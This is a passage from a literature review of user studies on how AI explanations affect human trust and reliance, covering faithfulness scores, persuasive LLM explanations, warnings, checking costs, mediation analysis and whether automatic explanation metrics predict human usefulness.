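Experts' ratings were 0.95 to 1.81 points higher when the highlighted region was sensible. The difference was significant in all eight comparisons, even after correcting for the number of tests. The faithfulness score never had a significant effect on their ratings. It came closest among doctors who saw sensible highlights on X-rays, whose ratings were 0.82 points lower when the score was low (p = 0.0026).

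Highlighting a sensible region raised experts' trust ratings by an average of 1.55 points when the explanation's faithfulness score was high and 1.15 points when it was low. The experts therefore reacted about three quarters as strongly to low-scoring explanations, which should hardly have affected their trust. If the score is 0.05, for example, the highlighted region reveals almost nothing about what the model looked at.

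Han and colleagues say in their abstract that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weaker, because only one of the four comparisons was significant. Doctors who couldn't tell male butterflies from female ones rated models 0.45 and 0.80 points higher when the faithfulness score was high. For students judging X-rays, the differences were 0.32 and 0.09. Most real explanations don't come with a faithfulness score, so laypeople would usually have even less information on which to base their trust.

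People are sometimes right to distrust a model whose explanation conflicts with what they know. The unexpected feature may be a real flaw, like the snow in the husky experiment, or a useful cue, like the word "Chicago" in hotel reviews. Han and colleagues' study can't show how often either happens, because every model in it supposedly had the same accuracy.

### Which features the explanation shows

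People may look for particular features in an explanation and judge the model by whether they find them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with 41 law students and a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The model relied on race and gender, which the students thought it should not use. It did not use prior jail time or prior failures to appear in court, which they thought it should.

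Each student saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | The two features they wanted | Would trust the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Shown | Absent | 9.1 |
| An explanation | Shown | Shown | 10 |
| An explanation | Absent | Absent | 70 |
| An explanation | Absent | Shown | 88 |

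The cleanest comparison is between the two explanations that showed the wanted features. Trust was 10% when the explanation also showed race and gender, and 88% when it did not. Each group had only about ten students, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 70% and 88% could be, because it amounts to one or two students. The reasons students gave for their answers also mostly concerned race and gender.

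All of these students judged the same model. The students who saw race and gender had a good reason to distrust it, and the others trusted it because the explanation left that reason out. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes, didn't prevent this.

An explanation that shows a forbidden feature can therefore be useful evidence against a model, while an explanation without one is weak evidence in its favour. The strength of that weaker evidence depends on how often the method leaves out a feature that the model uses. Suppose half of all models use race, and a method shows race for 90% of the models that use it and for none of the others. If race is absent from an explanation, the chance that the model uses it is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If the method shows race for only 20% of the models that use it, the chance is 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. A user who sees only the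 explanation can't tell which kind of method produced it.

Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that leaving features out of an explanation can make people trust a bad model. They didn't include a model that avoided race and gender, so their study doesn't measure whether the same people would have trusted a good model more.

### More explanation

Adding to an explanation gives people more to check, but it can also make an answer look better supported than it is. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson et al., 2024) tested this with six radiologists and 36 images of lung nodules. For a third of the images, the radiologists saw only the model's estimate of how likely the nodule was to be cancerous. For another third, they also saw the model's scores for visual attributes, such as how round the nodule was and how sharp its edge.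 For the rest, they saw the scores and a typical example image for each attribute. The model was wrong on half of the images in each set.

When the model was right, the radiologists were about equally confident in it however much explanation they saw. When it was wrong, their confidence in it tended to rise as they saw more explanation. In the earlier notation, b is positive and b + d is about zero, so d is negative.

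Their diagnoses showed a slightly different pattern. With the scores and example images, they did better than without an explanation when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if they were following the model more. With the scores alone, they did better when the model was right and about the same when it was wrong. So the example images, rather than the amount of explanation, may have caused the harm.

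This evidence is very weak because each result comes from six people judging six images, and the researchers report no significance tests. Each version of the display also used a different set of 12 nodules, some of which may have been harder to judge than others. The radiologists usually examine nodules in three dimensions, and the researchers think the flat images may have made them easier to influence. In normal use the model is right about 93% of the time, so following it more might improve the radiologists' overall accuracy, although the mistakes could include missed cancers.

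Language models can easily make an explanation longer, so it would be useful to know how length alone affects trust. In Palod and colleagues' exam study, people accepted more answers when they saw the model's full reasoning than when they saw a summary, but the two texts differed in content as well as length. A cleaner experiment would give the same reasons in fewer or more words, for both right and wrong answers.

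### Persuasive wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied how persuasive the style of explanations was while keeping their length roughly constant. In the study, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw nothing else. The others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

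The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately, but the results supported neither hypothesis. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the AI's prediction alone (p = 0.03), and the difference for somewhat persuasive explanations was not quite significant. The increase tapered off with extremely persuasive explanations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44).

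The increase in reliance therefore seems to come from having a prose explanation, and persuasive wording did not increase reliance further. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. They also made people slower to decide, even though the researchers started timing only after the whole text had appeared.

Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the gap was clearest for those who saw only the prediction. When people also saw explanations, their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. This explains why following a fairly good AI more often didn't make people more accurate. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

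Participants learned the correct answer after every decision. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, this kind of feedback helped people tell a good adviser from a bad one, so explanations might do more harm when people don't receive it. On the other hand, the participants had only 20 decisions to learn from.

Marusich and colleagues cite other experiments suggesting that people can find an explanation convincing without acting on it. Martens and colleagues used a language model to turn feature scores from SHAP into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the scores in 93% of cases and understood the model's reasoning much better, but they were no more likely to agree with its decisions. Danry and colleagues, by contrast, found that deceptive explanations could be more persuasive than honest ones. Marusich and colleagues themselves used good-faith arguments for whatever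 the AI had predicted, so their results don't show how people respond to deliberate deception.

### Stated limitations

An obvious way to reduce misplaced trust is to tell people what a model does badly. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* reports a test of this with 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw a melanoma score, a score for the assessment's reliability, and a heatmap. Before they began, one group received only basic information. Three groups also saw two example assessments, either both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer.

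The warning did not lower trust. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who received it rated their trust in the assessments at about 73 on average, compared with 67 for people who had only basic information. The examples that came with the warning could account for most of this increase, because people who saw the same kind of examples without the warning gave an average rating of about 71, which was not significantly different from 73. The result therefore doesn't show that admitting a weakness makes people more trusting. People did seem to take in the warning, since those who received it scored higher on a check of whether they had noticed it.

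The study measures *calibration*, meaning how close people's ratings came to the AI's actual performance. The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more for calibration than what they learned beforehand. Each person saw one of five sets of lesions. Which set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, and the information given beforehand explained a further 3%. The study does not give separate results for right and wrong assessments.

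Part of this difference probably comes from how calibration is calculated. Suppose everyone gave a trust rating of 70, but the AI was right about 70% of the lesions in one set and 90% in another. People who saw the first set would seem perfectly calibrated, and people who saw the second would seem 20 points off, even though their ratings were the same. The sets explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the information given beforehand explained another 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

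Trust also didn't become better calibrated as people worked through the 15 lesions. That is unsurprising, because they never learned which assessments were right.

Even if this warning had lowered trust, it might not have helped people discriminate between cases, because it applied equally to all of them. A warning that appeared only when the photograph was blurred would be more likely to help. General disclaimers may still be useful. Marusich and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which a persistent on-screen disclaimer tended to make people's reliance on a language model more appropriate. Other measures in that study reduced over-reliance but made people slower.

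### Effects on trust and on discrimination

None of these studies found a characteristic that lowers trust only when the model is wrong. Most couldn't have, because they didn't compare sound models with flawed ones or right answers with wrong ones. In the table, "untested" means a study made neither comparison, and a dash means the characteristic did not lower trust.

| Characteristic | Effect on trust | Lowers trust only when the model is wrong? | Effect on discrimination | Strength of evidence |
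|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any explanation, compared with none | Slightly higher on average | – | Accuracy on tasks barely improves | Moderate: many studies, but varied results |
| Faithful highlights, compared with none | **Lower** stated trust in the most accurate classifier, but more switching to its errors | No | Seems worse | Weak: one study with few errors per person |
| Random highlights, compared with faithful ones | **Lower** stated trust in a 76% accurate classifier | No: no clear drop for the worst classifier | Unclear | Weak: same study, and random highlights also look senseless |
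| Deliberately false reasons | **Lower** when people compare responses, no clear effect when they see one at a time | Untested | Untested | Moderate for trust: 99 people, one task |
| A low faithfulness score | **Lower** for laypeople in one of four comparisons | Untested | Untested | Weak |
| Highlights that conflict with an expert's knowledge | **Much lower**, even if the explanation is unfaithful | Untested | Untested | Moderate for trust: few people, but consistent results |
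| Race and gender shown as features | **Much lower** | Untested: the study had no sound model | Untested | Moderate for trust: very large effect, about ten people per group |
| Attribute scores and example images | Higher confidence in wrong answers only | – | Seems worse | Very weak: six people, no significance tests |
| A neutral explanation in prose, compared with a prediction alone | More reliance | – | Seems worse, with no change in accuracy | Moderate for reliance, weak for discrimination |
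| More persuasive wording | No further increase in reliance | – | No clear change in accuracy | Moderate: 320 people, planned analysis |
| A general statement of the model's limitations | No clear effect beyond that of examples | – | Untested | Moderate for trust: 418 people, one kind of warning |

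## Finding out why people respond to explanations as they do

In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people followed an AI more often when it gave explanations. How to make people more selective about following an AI depends on why they respond this way. If they do so because any explanation makes a system look competent, more faithful explanations won't help. Explanations that are easier to check might help if people follow the AI because they can't easily check its reasons.

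### Four accounts and what they predict

According to the *presence* account, people treat the existence of an explanation as a sign of competence and mostly ignore its content. According to the *agreement* account, they first decide whether they like the answer, then approve of any explanation that supports it. According to the *effort* account, people check an answer only when checking seems worth the trouble, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier. According to the *expectation* account, people lose trust when an explanation conflicts with their ideas about how someone should do the task.

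| Account | Effect of an explanation on correct outputs | Effect on incorrect outputs | Effect of an empty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | People accept more of them | People accept more of them | Same as a real one |
| Agreement | Little: people accept what they already believed | Little, for the same reason | Little |
| Cost | People accept as many or more | People accept fewer, if errors become easier to spot | None |
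| Expectation | People accept fewer if the reasons look wrong | People accept fewer if the reasons look wrong | Little, since it gives no reasons to object to |

Several of these accounts could be true, for different people or different tasks. Acceptance rates alone can't always distinguish them. If people accept more of both the correct and the incorrect outputs when given an explanation, they may have been impressed just to see one, or they may have read it and found it convincing.

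### Whether an empty explanation is enough

The presence account goes back to an experiment by Langer and colleagues in 1978, which Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. A researcher asked 120 people at a library copying machine for permission to go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if they heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and 93% if they heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). People were less willing to accept an empty reason for a bigger inconvenience. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Langer and colleagues proposed that people consider a reason's content carefully only when something prompts them to.

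Eiband and colleagues tested this with a nutrition app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones (for example, that the app needed the mother's age "because the algorithm takes [it] into account"), and ten saw real ones. Two people in the group without explanations agreed with the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", compared with nine who saw empty explanations and ten who saw real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

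The difference between 2 and 9 is unlikely to be due to chance, even with such small groups. But one of the supposedly empty explanations included the claim that people would get the best result with the recommended meal. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that claim.

Two larger studies found the pattern that the presence account predicts, though neither tested empty explanations. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews and answering law school admission questions. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In most earlier studies the AI had been more accurate, so anything that made people agree with it would raise their scores. In one study of fake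 reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. With accuracy matched, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. They did not significantly improve accuracy compared with showing only the AI's confidence.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers. They varied whether a language model's answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table adds d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, calculated from the pooled rates.

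| What people saw with the answer | Agreed with correct answers (%) | Agreed with incorrect answers (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 0.10 |

The negative values arise because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, but didn't make them worse at telling the two apart.

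People respond to more than the presence of an explanation, because some clearly read the content. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained both the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and the figures 213 million for Brazil's population and 430 million for South America's. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = .002). However, the contradictions occurred on only three questions, and people might have been more sceptical of those answers anyway.

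There is also some evidence that people can resist plausible explanations. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues showed people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about which Eurovision songs had won. Participants tended to follow their own intuitions, and those who saw these explanations were less likely to follow the AI. People may be harder to persuade when they already have an opinion.

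### Agreement with the answer

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in a model's reasoning about moral questions. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture, a short scenario, and a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning was sound, missing an important step, self-contradictory, or based on an invented detail. Participants first said whether it contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the model with similar judgements.

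| Reasoning | Said it contained an error (%) | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Agreement and trust correlated at 0.82, and Park and colleagues conclude that agreement was the dominant influence on trust. But each person gave the two ratings moments apart on the same scale, and someone who disagrees with a verdict has an obvious reason not to want more like it. The researchers measured agreement but didn't control it, and they acknowledge that their results don't show that agreement makes people less attentive.

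People's agreement with the verdict also depended partly on the reasoning. Contradictions and invented details lowered agreement by about 0.7 to 0.8 points. Those who missed an error reported nearly as much trust as people who saw sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who noticed one averaged 1.99. Asking about errors first may have made participants read more critically than they normally would, but they still overlooked about 60% of the missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common error in model reasoning that had no planted errors.

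The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. People reported errors 50.4% of the time when it was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident, though their trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people scrutinized confident reasoning less. But the percentages seem to include sound reasoning, since the average for flawed reasoning alone was about 58%. So a confident tone may have made people less willing to report errors in general, whether or not it made them worse at finding real ones.

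Agreement from an AI may also have misled experienced trivia players in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). The study paired 23 players with 16 AI systems over 24 matches and recorded 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer. Teams gave their own answer first, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AIs. Teams whose first answer was wrong failed to adopt a correct AI answer only 3.9% of the time overall, but 64.5% of the time when one AI had agreed with their wrong answer.

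Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but siding with two agreeing sources against one is often sensible. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. The 64.5% covers only cases that turned out badly. To show that the strategy was poor, we would also need to know how often a team was right when it agreed with an AI.

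### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong answers largely because checking isn't worth the effort. A simple version of their idea is that a person checks an answer if

w · s · L > k

where w is the chance she thinks the answer is wrong, s is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the cost of accepting a wrong answer, and k is the cost of checking.

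Suppose a wrong answer costs a user 50 cents, she thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and checking catches 90% of errors. Checking is then worth 9 cents to her. If it takes 12 cents' worth of effort, she won't check. An explanation that cuts the effort to 6 cents makes checking worthwhile. But if the explanation also makes the answer look more credible, so that she thinks the AI is wrong only 10% of the time, checking is worth only 4.5 cents and she accepts the answer unchecked. The presence of an explanation can therefore cancel the benefit of easier checking.

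Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people's use of explanations depends on the effort involved. In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation highlighted a path to that exit, and if the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 people, explanations reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions in large mazes but made no difference in small and medium ones. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium mazes too. In later studies, the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow, such as a highlighted path instead of a list of directions like "left, up, right".

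These mazes were ideal for the account based on the effort of checking, because a path is a complete proof that anyone can inspect, and every wrong path had a visible fault. A heatmap on an X-ray, however, doesn't prove a diagnosis. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes this easy. An explanation can still make it easier to check a whole model by suggesting what to test.

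Sources give people something to check, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment they raised agreement with correct answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. The benefit came partly from checking the sources and partly from seeing that they were there. People agreed with 80.5% of wrong answers that had no sources, 75.8% of those with sources they didn't open, and 63.0% of those where they opened at least one. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the last difference probably overstates the effect of reading them. People opened a source only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any.

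*Show me the evidence* and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* both report a fact-checking experiment in which people checked much more. Two documents were one click away on the same screen, and 64% of the 208 participants opened both for every claim. One group saw explanations of the AI's verdict, another saw explanations of its uncertainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the AI's certainty. The three groups used the AI's prediction about equally often (p = .164), and d′ was close to 1 in each.

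That result fits the cost account, since people who can easily read the evidence don't need an explanation of it. It also fits the presence account, because the restated verdict was itself a nearly empty explanation. The experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts, since everyone had the documents and saw some text. It did show that explanations can replace checking the documents. In the group with the restated verdict, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

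Explanations that cite evidence may persuade people for the same reason that sources do. Gor and colleagues found that trivia teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation referred to specific clues in the question. They didn't assign explanations at random, though, so the difference may have arisen because better AI systems cited more clues. Quotations were among the best predictors of which explanations teams chose, while the best predictor of a correct answer was whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question. Teams may sometimes have been swayed by what looked like evidence without checking it.

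### Reasons that look wrong

The strongest support for the expectation account is Han and colleagues' finding that experts preferred classifiers that seemed to rely on sensible parts of the input, almost regardless of how faithful the explanation was. Similarly, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. The presence of an explanation alone would not produce this effect, since people saw one either way.

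*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports that full explanations of a software agent's choices lowered trust compared with no explanation, even though the agent was trustworthy. Explanations of why it chose one action over another produced more trust than full ones. Unmet expectations could explain part of this, but the researchers suggest the full explanations may have been too long or complex.

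People may fail to notice a mismatch even when an explanation shows it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from their CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a chart of how factors such as grades and English skills had affected each score. When a score was too low, its chart was wrong too. For example, one chart counted an applicant's English against them even though they were fluent.

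People who saw the chart stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't, although the researchers had expected it to alert people to the errors. When the scores were accurate, the chart made little difference. It also made people feel they understood the algorithm better. This looks more like a presence effect than a response to reasons that seem wrong.

### Why mediation analysis isn't enough

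Researchers often try to identify a mechanism with mediation analysis. They change something, measure a possible intermediate step and an outcome, and estimate how much of the effect on the outcome passes through that step. Hunsicker and colleagues tested expectation violation as the intermediate step, measuring it by whether people said the algorithm had returned the value they expected. Accurate scores raised trust by 0.44 points on a five-point scale and lowered expectation violation by 0.62. Each extra point of violation went with 0.72 less trust. The drop in violation would therefore account for about 0.45 points of trust (0.62 × 0.72), so violated expectations seem to explain the whole effect.

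The experiment controlled the accuracy of the scores, so it gives good evidence that accuracy affected both answers. It didn't control expectation violation, so the 0.72 is only an association between two questionnaire answers, both of which could reflect a general impression of the algorithm.

Suppose accurate scores raise this general impression G by an amount t. People's answers about their expectations, M, and their trust, Y, are both equal to G plus random noise, and neither affects the other. Let r be the share of the variation in M, among people who saw equally accurate scores, that comes from G. A mediation analysis will then report

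effect through M = t · r

remaining effect = t · (1 − r)

With r = 0.8, M seems to carry 80% of the effect, although it carries none. If the noise in the two answers is equally large, swapping M and Y gives the same result, so the analysis can't show which comes first either. Hunsicker and colleagues had planned to treat perceived competence as the intermediate step, but changed their minds while writing the paper because they thought expectation violation came earlier. They disclose the change, and their reasoning is plausible, but it comes from theory, not the data.

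Another problem with the behavioural results is that participants rated each applicant before they said whether the algorithm's score was what they expected. Someone who had just given a rating far from the score might have called the score unexpected for that reason.

A stronger test would change people's expectations directly. Researchers could tell half of the participants that the algorithm marks harshly, then see whether a low score reduces their trust less than it reduces the other participants' trust. The warning might change other beliefs as well, but the test wouldn't depend on a correlation between two answers.

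### Experiments that separate the accounts

Empty explanations test the presence account directly, which is why Eiband and colleagues recommend them as a baseline. A good study would compare no explanation, an empty one and a real one, for both correct and incorrect outputs. The empty and real versions should match in length and appearance, and the empty one shouldn't add any claims, such as a promise of the best result. Showing that an empty explanation works as well as a real one takes a large sample. If people accept about 75% of answers, ruling out a difference of more than five percentage points takes roughly 1,600 independent judgements per group.

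Researchers can test whether people rate an explanation highly because they agree with its conclusion by attaching the same explanation to opposite conclusions. They could tell one group that an algorithm judged a job applicant suitable because of two years' experience and average grades, and tell another that it judged the applicant unsuitable for the same reasons. If people rate the explanation highly only when the conclusion matches their earlier opinion of the applicant, agreement is driving their ratings. The reasons have to be compatible with either conclusion, because reversing the verdict of a detailed argument would create a contradiction that people might notice whatever they thought of the verdict.

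To test whether people accept wrong answers because checking takes effort, researchers can keep the answer, explanation and evidence the same but vary how much work it takes to check them. One group might see the relevant passage beside the answer, while another has to find it in a long document. If effort matters, the first group should accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones. Both groups should see that sources exist, because some of Kim and colleagues' participants said that just having links made an answer more credible.

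Testing the expectation account requires a fourth manipulation. Extending Han and colleagues' butterfly lessons, a researcher could teach two groups different but equally valid ways to do a task, then show both groups the same explanations. Each explanation would fit one group's expectations and contradict the other's, so differences in the quality or appearance of the explanations couldn't account for the result.

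### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested such "cognitive forcing" in 2021, for example by making people wait before they saw the AI's explanation. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the results, people accepted fewer wrong answers with forcing, but also fewer correct ones.

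Cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking, but it doesn't necessarily make errors easier to recognise. That could explain why people also rejected more correct answers. They disliked it too, and people may avoid a product that makes them wait or do extra work. Explanations that argue both for and against an answer may be a gentler way to prompt reflection.

Most studies of appropriate reliance ask people to answer before they see the AI's answer, which is also a form of forcing. Gor and colleagues' trivia teams had to answer first, and they switched from a correct answer to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time.

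### Which account fits which setting

The presence account fits best when people can't easily judge the answer and have little to lose, as with the nutrition app. The cost account has the best experimental support because Vasconcelos and colleagues changed the cost directly, but they used an artificial task with answers people could verify. The agreement account seems most plausible for moral questions and matters of taste, where people have opinions but no simple way to check an answer. The evidence for it is weaker because neither Park and colleagues nor Gor and colleagues controlled whether people agreed with the AI.

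The expectation account fits experts best, since they have firm ideas about how to do the task. Expertise also makes errors easier to spot, but it can make people too attached to their own answers. In the trivia tournament, strong teams tended to reject too much correct advice and weak teams to accept too much wrong advice, though there were only nine teams. Hunsicker and colleagues found no sign that having some experience as a recruiter, as 40% of their participants did, changed the effect of the explanations.

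Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile. In an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when offered larger rewards for correct answers. Experiments with small payments may therefore exaggerate how often people would accept a wrong answer when an error would be serious. But professionals may have less time to check than paid volunteers do, which would lead them to accept more wrong answers.

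Early errors can quickly change how likely people think an AI is to be wrong. In the tournament, teams could stop an AI from answering questions on its own. One team did so immediately after an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was "Christ". Teams usually did this too late, but in 18% of cases they did it too early, by almost ten questions on average. Teams also learned from experience to choose the right AI when the two disagreed, with their success rate rising from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. A short experiment without feedback may therefore measure a reaction to explanations that changes once people have seen the AI succeed and fail.

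## Testing the method and its users in one study

Several studies have found that the explanation methods that do best on automatic tests are usually not the ones that help people most. If they were, researchers could do nearly all their testing by computer, which is faster and cheaper than running studies with people.

### Whether automatic scores predict what helps people

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people images with a network's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some people saw only this information, while others also saw a heatmap or the three training images from the chosen class that the network treated as most similar to the image. One kind of heatmap was a control, made by a separate program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture, so it contained no information about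 the network.

The table shows people's accuracy. The Extremal Perturbation method searches for the set of pixels that most raises the score of the network's label.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Varied objects (%) | Dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap of the most eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
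| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On varied objects, people were about as accurate with Grad-CAM as with a heatmap that ignored the network, and significantly more accurate with similar examples than with either. On dog breeds, similar examples and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly less accurate than they were with no explanation.

Response bias may explain some of the harm on dog breeds. The network's label was wrong for about two thirds of the images, because the researchers used equal numbers of correctly classified, misclassified and adversarial ones. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group in the dog column. Most explanations made people more likely to accept labels, even though most labels in this set were wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each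 kind occurs in practice, people shown similar examples did best on dogs, at 82.9%. A rule that accepted labels whenever the network's confidence was above a fixed threshold scored 81.1%.

They then compared people's accuracy with three common automatic scores, which all reward a heatmap for overlapping a hand-drawn box around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on varied objects, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. These scores were unlikely to predict warranted trust, because a faithful heatmap for the classifier that relied on snow would lie outside the box around the wolf and score badly. The comparison also covered only correctly classified images, so it can't show whether higher-scoring heatmaps help people catch mistakes.

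*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used an automatic score meant to measure faithfulness by how far the model's class score falls when the highlighted pixels are deleted. Participants studied a classifier's answers to 15 images in three rounds of five. After each round, they predicted its answers to new images without seeing explanations. One classifier was a new version of the biased husky and wolf classifier. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no explanations and 61.4% for people who had seen uninformative heatmaps.

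On a harder task, telling kit foxes from red foxes, none of the six methods helped. Faithfulness scores did not predict this, and across methods and tasks they were at most weakly, and possibly negatively, related to usefulness. The visual similarity of the two classes' highlighted regions was a better predictor. A heatmap on a fox's ear shows which part of the image the classifier is using, but not what about the ear matters. Because deletion tests are unreliable, these results are stronger evidence against this way of measuring faithfulness than against the value of faithfulness itself.

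Tests with people can also measure the wrong thing. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) used a technique from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception. They showed 62 people between 5% and 60% of a face's pixels and asked whether the face was happy or angry. Each explanation method determined which pixels to show first. People were consistently most accurate with Guided Backpropagation and least accurate with the plain gradient. When the network itself classified the partly hidden faces, no method was clearly best.

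Biessmann and Refiano conclude that automatic scores don't represent what is useful to people. But Guided Backpropagation, the method that did best in their study, had failed the randomisation test. It traces edges, which are very useful for recognising a smile. Their study probably measured how recognisable the face was after each method was applied, and Guided Backpropagation might have done just as well with a badly flawed network.

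### Scores and opinions

Automatic scores don't predict people's opinions of explanations much better. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. People judged whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged these ratings and compared the averages with seven automatic metrics.

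Only one metric was significantly related to the average rating (r = 0.31, p = 0.004), and it accounted for about 9% of the variation. Its name is the "trust score", but it doesn't measure anyone's trust. It is the ratio

d_other / d_predicted

where d_predicted is the counterfactual's average distance to the nearest training cases of its predicted class, and d_other is the same for the closest other class. A high score means that the counterfactual is a typical member of its class.

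The other six metrics had correlations below 0.1 in size, partly because some correlations were positive in one dataset and negative in another. For example, explanations that changed a more diverse set of features had lower ratings for mushrooms but higher ones for obesity. Combinations of metrics usually predicted ratings worse than guessing the average. But with only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

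The signs of the correlations are also in some doubt. Participants answered from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a low number was a good rating. Liedeker and colleagues interpret positive correlations as preferences, which is right only if they reversed the ratings first, and they don't describe doing so. If they didn't, people liked explanations with higher trust scores *less*.

An automatic score may also become less informative once developers start aiming for it. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied systems that answer a question and pick out supporting sentences. A public leaderboard ranks these systems by how well their answers and sentences match those chosen by annotators. The researchers asked 75 people to rate 15 systems, ten from the leaderboard. Most correlations between automatic scores and ratings were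 below 0.5, and the leaderboard's main score became less correlated with people's ratings over successive 12-month periods. That trend is only suggestive because it is based on very few systems, each rated by five people.

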